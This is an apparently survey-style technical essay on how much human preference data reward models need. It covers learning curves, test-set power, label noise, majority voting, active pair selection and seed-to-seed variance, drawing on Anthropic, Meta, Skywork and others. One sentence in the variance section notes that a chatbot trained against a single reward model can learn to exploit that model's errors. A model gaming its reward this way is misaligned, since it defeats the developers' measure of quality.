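Bai and colleagues wanted to use the formula to decide whether to collect more data or train a larger reward model. They estimated that matching the gain from doubling the data would require a reward model more than four times as large. WebGPT's figures show an even greater advantage for more data, while those from the summaries show an advantage for a larger model. The better choice seems to depend on the task and the project's starting point, so a developer would be unwise to rely on a slope estimated in another project.

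The formula also does not hold for all preference data. Accuracy rose less regularly when Anthropic trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together. When the team trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, the curves changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted them.

Anthropic trained each reward model for a single pass through the data and used its accuracy after 10,000 comparisons as an estimate for a dataset of 10,000. This method produces the entire curve of accuracy against dataset size from one training run, but a model partway through a run differs slightly from one that a developer has tuned for a small dataset. The early part of the curve may therefore be too low, which would make extra data look more valuable than it is.

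### When it makes sense to follow the curve

Developers can check a reward model's accuracy after every batch of comparisons and keep collecting while it rises, as long as they use fresh comparisons for the final accuracy figure. Repeated checks produce false positives in an ordinary significance test, but training a reward model is a prediction problem with no null hypothesis to reject. If the next batch adds nothing, the developer loses the money spent on it but can still use the comparisons for evaluation or for a later reward model.

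The rule is weak because a logarithmic curve has no plateau. Each doubling of the dataset adds the same number of points but costs twice as much as the one before. If a comparison costs $1 and a doubling adds one point, that point costs $10,000 when going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000, and $700,000 when going from 700,000 to 1.4 million. The curve is still rising in both cases, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop, and in practice their budget sets the limit.

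A more useful rule is to buy the next batch if its expected gain is worth the price. With Anthropic's slope, another 10,000 comparisons add 0.18 points of accuracy to a dataset of 80,000, but only 0.01 points to one of 1.4 million. The developer still has to decide how much a point is worth, which is difficult because accuracy matters only as a means to a better chatbot.

Touvron and colleagues seem too optimistic in arguing that, other things being equal, any improvement in the reward model translates directly into a better chatbot. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better response, and on seven newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to more than 90, scores on the other tests sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes hardly changed. If higher accuracy on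 one test does not reliably carry over even to similar tests, developers should not count on it to produce a better chatbot.

### How precisely a developer can see the curve

The rule also assumes that the developer can tell whether accuracy is still rising. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, and its final helpfulness reward model predicted 63.2% of the held-out helpfulness comparisons correctly. For a single batch of 1,000, the standard error of that accuracy is

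√(0.632 × 0.368 / 1,000) = 1.5 percentage points

This is more than the gain from doubling the data in two of the three projects above. If the developer tests the old reward model on one set of 1,000 comparisons and the new one on a different 1,000, both results contain sampling error, and the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. A true gain of one point would look like a loss about a third of the time. If the extra data had added nothing, accuracy would still appear to rise half the time.

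A week of collection usually adds far too little data to double the total. Meta's fourteenth batch was its largest, but it increased the total by only 21%. At 1.0 to 1.8 points per doubling, the expected gain from that batch is 0.3 to 0.5 points, which is far too small to detect with 1,000 test comparisons.

Developers can reduce the standard error of an accuracy figure by pooling the held-out comparisons from all batches. Using 14,000 comparisons instead of 1,000 lowers it from 1.5 percentage points to 0.4. Meta pooled its test sets for the final accuracy figures but reported helpfulness and safety separately, so each figure may be based on fewer than 14,000 comparisons.

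Developers can further reduce the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two reward models by testing both on the same comparisons. Suppose that, out of 1,000 comparisons, both models predict 580 correctly and 320 incorrectly, only the new model is right on 55, and only the old one is right on 45. The new model is then one percentage point more accurate. Because the models differ on only 100 comparisons, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(0.1/1,000), or 1.0 percentage points.

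Here is what each design can detect, if the two reward models differ on 10% of comparisons:

| Test comparisons | Standard error of the difference | Minimum detectable gain at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| A separate 1,000 for each reward model | 2.2 points | 6.0 points |
| The same 1,000 for both | 1.0 points | 2.8 points |
| A separate 14,000 for each | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| The same 14,000 for both | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

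Only the last design would reliably detect the one-point gain from a typical doubling. If the reward models differed on 20% of comparisons instead, the smallest gain that design could reliably detect would be 1.1 points. These figures also leave out the small change in accuracy that would come from retraining the same reward model with a different random seed.

Detecting a gain of 0.3 points, the lower estimate for Meta's last batch, would take about 90,000 shared test comparisons, more than a third of the size of the batch. So it makes more sense to test for a plateau after each doubling of the dataset than after each week.

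Small test sets are more useful for detecting the overall trend than for detecting recent gains. Meta's dataset doubled eight times between the first batch and the last. If accuracy rose by one point per doubling, the total rise would be eight points, which is easy to detect even with a separate set of 1,000 comparisons at each end. A developer can therefore be confident that more data has helped over a whole project and still have little idea whether it is helping now. Meta's plot also covers reward models of several sizes, and a rise in all of them is more convincing than a rise in one. However, these results are not independent if the models share training and test data.

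Pooling old and new test comparisons means testing the reward model partly on responses from earlier versions of the chatbot, when a developer mostly needs it to judge the current version. Testing only on the newest batch avoids this, but the comparisons get harder as the chatbot improves. Meta's raters recorded how strongly they preferred the response they chose, and the share of close pairs grew as the chatbot improved. The helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons where the rater found one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the rater was unsure.

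If 10% of the test comparisons moved from the clearest category to the closest one, accuracy would fall by 2.6 points with no change in the reward model, enough to hide the gain from two doublings. A developer who saw accuracy level off from batch to batch might conclude that the reward model had learned all it could, when in fact the test had become harder. Developers can avoid this error by testing every reward model on the same comparisons or by plotting a separate curve for each strength of preference.

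### What developers disclose now

Today's leading developers have stopped publishing how much preference data they collect, so outsiders cannot check how they apply the rule. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents for six families of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The survey covers about three years, up to Claude 4 in May 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. One of its ten questions is how much human preference data each developer collected.

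Chalkidis found that, across the whole period, developers mostly explain what kind of judgment they asked raters for, but reveal little about how they chose the prompts or who the raters were. In the recent documents, developers do not disclose how they collected human feedback. Meta's Llama reports illustrate the change. The 2023 report lists the size of every weekly batch, but the 2024 report on Llama 3 gives only percentages, such as 82% of comparisons for general English, without the total.

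Chalkidis is mainly concerned that this secrecy hides the work of raters. It also hides how accuracy changes with the size of the dataset. A company that now trains on 10 million human comparisons could have found that accuracy keeps rising, and one that trains on 20,000 could have found that it doesn't, but neither result would be public. The learning curves published in detail come from models that are now several generations old.

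### Less need for human labels in training

The published totals stop growing partly because of secrecy and partly because developers have found ways to train with fewer human comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from late 2022, a model chooses between responses according to written principles. The project used about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. For harmlessness, it used about 183,000 AI-labelled comparisons, where Anthropic had earlier relied on 44,000 human ones. Chalkidis found that developers increasingly rely on AI-generated data.

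Developers can often do without comparisons for mathematics and code, because a program can check whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and the model trains on the result. These verifiable rewards have no rater error, though a test can still miss a bug. For tasks without a single correct answer, developers can use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for a good response. An AI judge can apply a prompt's rubric to any number of responses, so the human work grows with the number of prompts rather than the number of pairs.

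Liu and colleagues point out that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences. People are still needed for questions of tone, taste and judgment, where they probably disagree most. Developers may therefore need fewer human comparisons in total, but more for each thing they want to learn.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

The largest recent case with open documentation is Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of eight reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI. Liu and colleagues assembled 40 million comparisons, mostly by reusing public datasets from more than 40 sources, and trained the models on 26 million of them. The training set is 18 times as large as the one Meta collected for Llama 2, but people chose the preferred response in only a small share of its comparisons.

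The first of the work's two stages produced about 1 million pairs, combining human and AI labels in eight rounds. An AI model first described each pair and wrote a guideline for judging it. Human raters then checked a portion of the pairs under a strict protocol, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI models on other points, but had to make the final choice themselves.

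The human labels served mainly as a test set, while the reward model trained on AI labels. After each round, the team checked the reward model's predictions on the human-labelled pairs and searched the unchecked data for similar pairs. It added eight pairs for each wrong prediction, two for a correct prediction made with 75% confidence, and one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Several AI models then labelled the new pairs, guided by similar human-labelled examples in the prompt, and the team combined their votes.

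The second stage involved no human raters. The best reward model from the first stage scored tens of millions of remaining pairs, and a pair kept its existing label if the model's prediction matched it with high confidence. AI models did the remaining labelling and filtering, with help from another reward model trained only on human-verified labels. Fewer than 4% of the final training pairs came from the first stage, which involved people, and AI models supplied the training labels in that stage too.

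One of the new reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averages 79.3 points on seven benchmarks. The company's earlier model of the same size, which trained on about 80,000 pairs, averages 69.1. Going from 80,000 to 26 million pairs takes 8.3 doublings, so the improvement is 1.2 points per doubling, close to the rate in the human-labelled curves from 2020 to 2022. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the new reward model starts from a different language model, its labels went through more checking, and an average of benchmarks is not the same as accuracy on held-out human choices. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the quality of the selection as well as the quantity of data.

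When a team trains a reward model on AI labels and uses human labels to choose between versions, the number of human labels limits how small an improvement the team can detect. If two versions differ on 10% of comparisons, a test set of 2,000 human-labelled pairs can detect a two-point difference in accuracy with 80% power. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 7,850 pairs, regardless of how many AI-labelled pairs the team used for training.

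## Label noise, repeated labels and the choice of pairs

Two preference datasets of the same size can contain very different amounts of information. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on samples of four public datasets. In one comparison on RewardBench, a model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, outperformed one trained on 140,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Subject matter probably explains much of that gap, but label errors and the choice of pairs matter too.

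### What random flips cost

Suppose that a random slip reverses each recorded choice with probability ε, the label noise rate. If the true win rate is p, with a preference margin of δ, then

recorded win rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)δ

Random flips therefore multiply the margin by 1 − 2ε. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². For a true win rate of 60% and 80% power, this gives:

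| Label noise rate | Recorded win rate | Increase in comparisons | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | none | 197 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.6 times | 307 |
| 20% | 56% | 2.8 times | 546 |
| 30% | 54% | 6.25 times | 1,227 |
| 40% | 52% | 25 times | 4,906 |

The same penalty appears in theory about training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (*Provably Robust DPO*, 2024) study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a simplified chatbot with d parameters and n comparisons, they prove that the error is at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). Keeping this bound constant therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as noise-free labels would. This is an upper bound, so the increase for real networks may differ.

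Their method also corrects the training loss. At 30% noise, it multiplies the loss for the recorded choice by 1.75 and subtracts 0.75 times the loss for the opposite choice. On average, this equals the loss on clean labels, so the shrunken margins return to their full size. But the correction can't restore the lost information, and it requires an estimate of ε.

One way to estimate ε is to have two raters judge the same pairs. If they err independently at the same rate and agree on a share A of pairs, then 2A − 1 equals (1 − 2ε)². Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 73% among InstructGPT's raters, which would mean a noise rate of 16% and require 2.2 times as many comparisons as noiseless labels would. This calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake, but two people with different tastes can both record their preferences correctly, so measuring what people prefer probably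 requires fewer extra comparisons.

A single noise rate can also be misleading, because raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out. An average of 30% could combine 10% on half the prompts and 50% on the rest. The first half would need 1.6 times as many comparisons as it would without noise, while no amount of data would be enough for the second.

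### Why accuracy hides the loss

Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in each of their four datasets and trained reward models from four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. This seems hard to reconcile with the formula, which makes a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped equivalent to a clean dataset only 16% of its size.

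Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. Suppose that raters prefer response A 80% of the time. With 30% of choices flipped, A wins 62% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly will predict 62%, and the gap between the two scores will fall from 1.39 to 0.49. It will still score A higher, so its accuracy will not change. Shen and colleagues also found that their models' predictions moved towards 50% as they flipped more labels.

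With a limited dataset, each estimated gap also has a standard error, and a small gap is easier for chance to reverse. The damage from 30% noise then depends on how well the clean data had measured the gap:

| Size of the gap on clean data | Right response scored higher, clean | Right response scored higher, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 84% | 66% |
| 2 standard errors | 98% | 79% |
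| 5 standard errors | nearly 100% | 98% |

A large dataset has many gaps of the last kind, so it can lose some information with little effect on accuracy. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, reward models needed only 10–25% of Anthropic's data to reach 95% of their full accuracy. Anthropic's learning curve also suggests a modest loss. Accuracy rises by one point per doubling of the data, so reducing a dataset to 16% of its size, or halving it 2.6 times, lowers accuracy by 2.6 points. Recovering those points with additional noisy comparisons would still take 6.25 times as much data.

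The percentages from Shen and colleagues also make the models look more robust than they are, because a coin flip already gets 50%. A reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 90% of it falls to 63%, losing about a third of its advantage over chance. The worst result was for a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data, which kept 78.9% of its accuracy. If that model started at 65%, it ended at about 51%.

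Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, is no better as a warning sign. With 30% noise, the calibration error on one dataset fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Shen and colleagues note that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always predicting the average, which is 50% when response order is random.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how label noise affects a model trained on the labels. They treated a large reward model's choices as the true preferences, corrupted them at different rates, and used the results to train a smaller language model with DPO. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the reward model preferred the smaller model's responses after training to its responses before. Another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10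 points when noise was below 30%, but by 20–30 points when it was above 40%. The formula predicts a similar acceleration, since going from 10% to 20% noise less than doubles the data needed, while going from 40% to 45% quadruples it.

### Errors that lean one way

Random flips weaken a measured preference but do not reverse it as long as ε is below 50%, whereas systematic errors can reverse it. Suppose careful raters prefer a long, correct answer 60% of the time, but hurried raters skim it, so it wins only 45% of recorded choices. After 100 comparisons, the result is inconclusive. After 10,000, it is ten standard errors below an even split, and the evaluator wrongly concludes with confidence that the other answer is better.

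A reward model trained on the same data would learn that people prefer short answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that models are likely to learn such errors because they bias labels in a consistent direction on particular types of prompt, and raters who work under the same conditions may share them.

Some consistent errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and shifted the ratings systematically. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without noise. Random labels lowered accuracy to 80.4% when they made up a quarter of the data and to 75.7% when they made up half. The systematic shifts may have done little damage because they only made preferences look stronger or weaker, without favouring any type of response.

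### New pairs or repeated labels

A developer can reduce random noise by asking several raters about each pair and keeping the majority choice. If each label is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

The alternative is to spend the same three labels on three different pairs. For closely matched responses, a label that is right with probability q carries (2q − 1)² times as much information as a perfect one. One majority label is therefore worth 0.32 perfect labels, and three single labels are worth 0.48. With a budget of 3,000 labels, the totals are:

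| Labels per pair | Pairs | Majority is right | Equivalent number of perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 70% | 480 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 78.4% | 323 |
| 5 | 600 | 83.7% | 272 |
| 11 | 273 | 92.2% | 194 |

Keeping the vote counts, so that a unanimous pair gets more weight than a 2–1 split, raises the figure for three labels from 323 to 371. That is still well below 480, so OpenAI's decision to collect a single judgment for most InstructGPT comparisons was probably statistically sound as well as cheaper.

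Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached the same conclusion for image classification and showed how to find unreliable raters without repeated labels. Their algorithm trains a model on the raw labels, checks how often each rater agrees with the model's predictions, gives less weight to labels from raters who rarely agree with it, and trains again. The method requires rater identifiers and many labels from each person. It also fails if the raters are so poor that the first model learns little, which is why the advantage of single labels holds only above a threshold of rater quality. Preferences pose a further problem, because a rater who often disagrees with the model may be careless or have unusual taste.

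As in evaluation, repeated labels are the better choice when new pairs are expensive or when developers want to know how much people disagree. In the 70% example, three labels per pair are as good value as one once producing a pair costs about as much as one label. Two chatbot answers to an existing prompt cost very little, but two attempts by a coding agent at a long task could easily cost more than several labels.

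Test sets are another exception. If test labels are right 70% of the time, a perfect reward model scores only 70%, and a true gain of one point raises the measured score by only 0.4 points. Adding more pairs with single labels makes the score more precise but leaves the ceiling at 70%, while taking the majority of eleven labels per pair raises it to 92%. If the goal is only to find out which of two reward models is better, it is still better to spend the budget on new pairs when they are cheap, because random noise shrinks the difference between the models without changing its direction.

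Developers can also buy better labels instead of more labels. If a careful label costs ten times as much as a quick one and is always right, the formula favours quick labels as long as they are wrong less than 34% of the time. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 with cheap ones at $0.10 on five classification tasks. It found that budgets of up to $64 were best spent entirely on cheap labels, budgets above $1,024 entirely on good ones, and budgets in between on a mixture. The formula doesn't account for this effect of budget. Cheap labels add little once a developer can afford enough good ones to bring the model close to its best performance.

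### Pairs that become harder to separate

How much a comparison teaches also depends on the two responses. Meta's reward models for Llama 2 predicted strong preferences much better than weak ones, for safety as well as helpfulness:

| Rater's description of the chosen response | Accuracy, helpfulness | Accuracy, safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
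| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

As Meta's Llama 2-Chat improved, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. It takes about 22 labels to establish a preference that 80% of people share, but 785 for one that 55% share. Each comparison in Meta's large final batches therefore probably provided less information than an early one.

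Meta tried to keep the responses different by drawing them from two versions of the model and varying how randomly each version chose its words. It also used the strength ratings in training by requiring a larger gap between scores when the rater's preference was stronger. This training change raised helpfulness accuracy from 62.5% to at most 63.0%, a gain too small to detect reliably even with 14,000 shared test comparisons.

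*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes comparing responses to different prompts. If scores are normally distributed, the scores in such pairs differ more on average than those of two responses to the same prompt, so raters make fewer mistakes. But it is hard to say what it would mean to prefer a response to one prompt over a response to another, such as a good poem over a mediocre answer about taxes.

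### Twelve million pairs without a gain

The clearest evidence that adding preference pairs can fail to improve a reward model comes from experiments in Skywork-Reward-V2 on an early version of its dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to the small initial training set, and the reward model did not improve. With curated pairs, scores kept rising as the dataset grew. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the full dataset, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

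Random label flips alone probably don't explain why the 12 million uncurated pairs didn't help. Even at a noise rate of 45%, they would be equivalent to 120,000 clean pairs, which should have improved a model that started from about 80,000. The uncurated pairs may have repeated what the model already knew, or their labels may have been wrong in consistent ways. Another experiment supports the second explanation. Liu and colleagues took pairs that their checks had rejected, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and added them to the training data. Scores improved at every stage, whereas reversing the labels would have had no effect if they had been random.

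The gain from curation depended on how carefully people worked. Labels from raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points, from a starting score of 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when raters also had a description of the task and a guideline for judging it, and 3.2 points under the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools. Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain may therefore be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is harder to explain that way.

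### Choosing pairs by expected information

Instead of filtering pairs after collection, a developer can choose which ones to label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the expected information from one comparison, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is

information = p(1 − p) × (difference in features)²

Here p is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. The formula is for a reward based on a single feature. Suppose that this feature is the number of factual errors, and that a response with one error fewer wins 60% of the time. The information about how much raters mind errors is then:

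| Difference in errors | Better response wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 77% | 1.59 |
| 6 | 92% | 2.67 |
| 12 | 99% | 1.09 |

The most uncertain comparison is uninformative here because the two responses do not differ in the feature. When they differ greatly, the outcome is so predictable that observing it adds little. The best pairs differ clearly in the feature, but not so much that the outcome is nearly certain.

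Real reward models use thousands of features, so each comparison contributes a matrix of information instead of a single number. D-optimal design, a statistical method for planning experiments, selects the set of comparisons whose combined matrix has the largest determinant, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about all the coefficients. Suppose a reward depends on accuracy and length, and each comparison varies only one of them. If all 100 comparisons vary accuracy, the determinant is proportional to 100 × 0 = 0, because the data contain no information about length. A 90–10 split gives 900, and an even split gives the maximum of 2,500.

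The survey also describes a 2026 method that uses D-optimality to choose the comparison and the rater together. The method assumes that how closely choices follow the reward varies by rater and by subject. If a programmer's choices are twice as sensitive to quality differences in code as in poetry, their choice between two closely matched code answers gives about four times as much information as their choice between two similarly matched poems. Optimal design has the weakness that its calculations depend on the reward model the data are supposed to improve. For deep networks, the calculations rely on approximations, and according to the survey, researchers have not fully studied how good these are.

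### How much active selection saves

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested nine ways of choosing pairs of responses. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote responses. A group of small neural networks predicted the quality of every response, and the spread of their predictions measured the uncertainty. A selection rule then picked two responses, an AI judge rated them, and the networks trained on the result before the next batch.

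Two of the rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, were new. DRTS draws plausible scores at random from the networks' predictions and pairs a response that looks best with one that looks worst. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap in scores under optimistic assumptions. The table compares them with four other rules by how much the data improved a reward model and how much it improved a chatbot, averaged over four benchmarks.

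| Pairs selected | Chatbot gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 1.6 points | 29.7 points |
| Two responses likely to be best (DTS) | 2.3 points | 22.4 points |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one | 13.7 points | 10.0 points |
| DRTS | 12.7 points | 31.2 points |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 points | 33.9 points |

With the new rules, chatbots trained on 5,000–10,000 pairs outperformed chatbots trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models benefited much less, needing about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, or roughly a third fewer. Their results with random selection were also within 2 points of those with InfoMax, a difference that Melikidze and colleagues attribute to variation between runs.

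The Qwen result shows the danger of relying only on pairs with large quality gaps. Always comparing the same strong and weak models worked well for the chatbot but produced a poor reward model, probably because the pairs lacked variety. If a developer follows Meta's practice of collecting comparisons on the latest chatbot's responses, pairing those responses with much worse answers would make labelling easier, but the reward model also has to separate good answers from slightly better ones.

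These savings are in the number of labels, and the computing cost of generating 30 responses to every prompt may cancel them out unless labels are expensive. The judge was a language model, so the experiment does not show how much a developer would save with human raters. On the prompts from Skywork's earlier dataset, the original curated pairs produced better reward models than active selection did.

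*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found nearly the opposite, that pairs with a small predicted gap are better for training a chatbot over several rounds. The two results may be compatible, since information peaks at an intermediate gap, and whether smaller or larger gaps are better depends on the gaps in the available pairs. The 2024 experiments also used simulated labels and assumed that every pair costs the same to judge. People probably take longer to judge close pairs and make more errors on them, which would reduce the advantage of those pairs.

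## How much reward model estimates vary

If a developer collected preference data again with new raters and prompts and trained a second reward model on it, that model would score responses differently from the first. Held-out accuracy may not reveal the difference, because two reward models that are each right on 70% of comparisons may be wrong about different ones. The differences matter because developers usually train a chatbot against one reward model, and the chatbot can learn to exploit that model's particular errors.

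### Four sources of variation

| Source | What changes in a repeat | What reduces the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and pairs | Which responses raters happen to see | More prompts and pairs |
| Raters | Whose tastes and mistakes enter the data | More raters |
| Random seed | The order of the data and the starting values of new weights | Averaging several training runs |
| Pretrained model | Which features of a response the reward model can use | Combining several pretrained models |

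Suppose that, for one pair of responses, the predicted difference in reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 due to prompts and pairs, 0.4 due to raters and 0.3 due to the seed. If these sources are independent, their variances add up to 0.50, so the total standard deviation is 0.71. A developer who trains ten reward models on the same data will see only the variation due to the seed, which has a standard deviation of 0.3.

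Averaging the ten models lowers the total standard deviation only to 0.65, because they all share the same prompts and raters. But the developer would calculate a standard error of 0.3/√10, or 0.09, from the spread of the ten, which would make the average look about seven times as precise as it is.

### Why only differences in reward matter

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change a Bradley–Terry model's predictions. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt.

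Suppose one reward model gives two responses rewards of 8 and 6, and another gives them 3 and 1. Both models put the gap at 2 and predict the same choices, even though the variance of the first response's reward across the two models is 12.5.

The constant makes no difference to the chatbot either. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that, under the standard training objective, the ideal chatbot's probability of giving a response is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ controls how closely training holds the chatbot to its starting point. Adding a constant to every r multiplies all these products by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled to add up to 1.

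The meaningful quantity is therefore the variance of reward differences. To measure it across several reward models, a developer can subtract one response's reward from the other's within each model, then compare the differences across models. Alternatively, the developer can add a penalty during training that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward model uncertainty, calls this a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

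### Standard errors for a linear reward model

In the simplest case, raters compare the same two responses 100 times and choose A 75 times. The estimated difference in reward is the log-odds, ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. Its standard error is

1/√(n p(1 − p)) = 1/√(100 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.23

The 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.55, which corresponds to a win rate between 66% and 83%.

A reward model also has to predict choices between responses that no rater has compared. In a linear reward model, the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let z be the list of differences in features between the two responses in a comparison. The information matrix adds up what all the comparisons reveal about the weights:

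I = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ

For a new pair with feature differences z₀, the variance of the predicted difference in reward is approximately

z₀ᵀ I⁻¹ z₀

The precision of a prediction therefore depends on the pair of responses being compared. Suppose the only features are length and accuracy, and the data contain 1,000 comparisons on which raters are split almost evenly. In every comparison, the two responses differ by one unit in length and one unit in accuracy. The longer response is more accurate in 950 comparisons and less accurate in the other 50.

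| New pair | Comparisons of this kind | Standard error of the predicted difference |
|---|---|---|
| One unit longer, one unit more accurate | 950 | 0.06 |
| One unit longer, one unit less accurate | 50 | 0.28 |
| Ten units longer, ten units less accurate | 0 | 2.8 |

Held-out comparisons would mostly resemble the 950, so accuracy on them would be a poor measure of how the reward model handles long, inaccurate answers. The last row shows that the standard error grows in proportion to the distance from an even match.

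The formula also implies that, with d features and n comparisons, the variance of the predicted difference, weighted by p(1 − p) and averaged over the training comparisons, is exactly d/n. When raters are nearly evenly split, the typical standard error is therefore 2√(d/n). A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 features, so 100,000 comparisons give a standard error of 0.40, or about 10 percentage points of win rate. Reducing it to 0.10 would take 1.6 million comparisons. The error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues proved for DPO also shrinks in proportion to √(d/n).

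Bounds for more flexible reward functions are much weaker. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove one for any sufficiently smooth function of the features. At best, the error shrinks at the rate

n^(−α/(2α + d))

where α measures smoothness. With α = 2 and four features, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With 4,096 features, it would take 2²⁰⁵⁰ times as much, a number with more than 600 digits. Real reward models improve measurably with each doubling of the data, so their task must be far easier than the worst case this bound allows for. One likely reason is that preferences depend on relatively few combinations of features.

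### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

The linear theory treats the features as fixed, but developers usually train the whole network, so the features change during training. It also assumes that training reaches the single best set of weights. A neural network has many good sets of weights, and developers often stop after one pass through the data, so the result depends partly on the random seed.

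The variance formula also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that choices are independent, which they are not when raters have consistent tastes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that classical theory deals with a fixed set of competitors, while a chatbot keeps generating new responses, and that developers often use early results to decide which comparisons to collect next. The linear formula is still a useful guide to which predictions are least certain, but its standard errors are only rough. Developers can instead retrain the reward model and see how its predictions change.

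### How much the seed matters

To test how stable their training was, Melikidze and colleagues trained a reward model five times on the same AI-labelled dataset, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and changing only the seed. They then repeated the training five times with one seed, so that the runs differed only in small computational details, such as the order of rounding operations. The table shows the standard deviation of the scores on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench.

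| Category | Five different seeds | Five runs with one seed |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Focus | 2.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Mathematics | 3.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Precise instruction following | 3.1 points | 0.7 points |
| Safety | 3.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Ties | 7.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Average of all categories | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |

The overall score is more stable than any category score, partly because gains in one category offset losses in another. The seed used for the repeated runs scored nine points above the five-seed average on safety and five points below it on focus, but its overall score was within a point of the average. Two reward models with the same overall benchmark score could therefore lead to noticeably different chatbots when used in training.

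The standard deviation of 1.1 points is also imprecise because it comes from only five runs. Its 95% interval is about 0.7 to 3.2 points. Some of the variation may come from the test's limited size, since two equally good reward models that disagree on some questions will rarely get identical scores on a finite test.

Even a standard deviation of 1.1 points across seeds is large compared with the gain of one or two points that developers have reported from doubling a dataset. If a developer trains one reward model on each of two datasets, variation between seeds alone produces a standard error of 1.6 points in the difference between their scores. Detecting a true gain of one point with 80% power would take about 19 training runs on each dataset.

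Melikidze and colleagues also varied the seed used to choose which pairs to label, while keeping the candidate responses and the AI judge's scores fixed. The standard deviation on RewardBench 2 was 2.5 points with DRTS, which chooses pairs partly at random, and 1.1 points with DeltaUCB, which uses no randomness to choose them. Sampling different pairs may therefore add more variation than retraining on the same ones, but with five runs per method, the gap could easily be due to chance.

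### An ensemble of ten reward models

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured how much the reward for a particular response varies, which benchmark scores don't show. They used an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same responses. To build it, they trained a reward model based on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, then froze the network and attached nine more output layers, or heads. Each head calculated its own reward from the same 2,048 features, and they trained all ten heads on the same public preference data.

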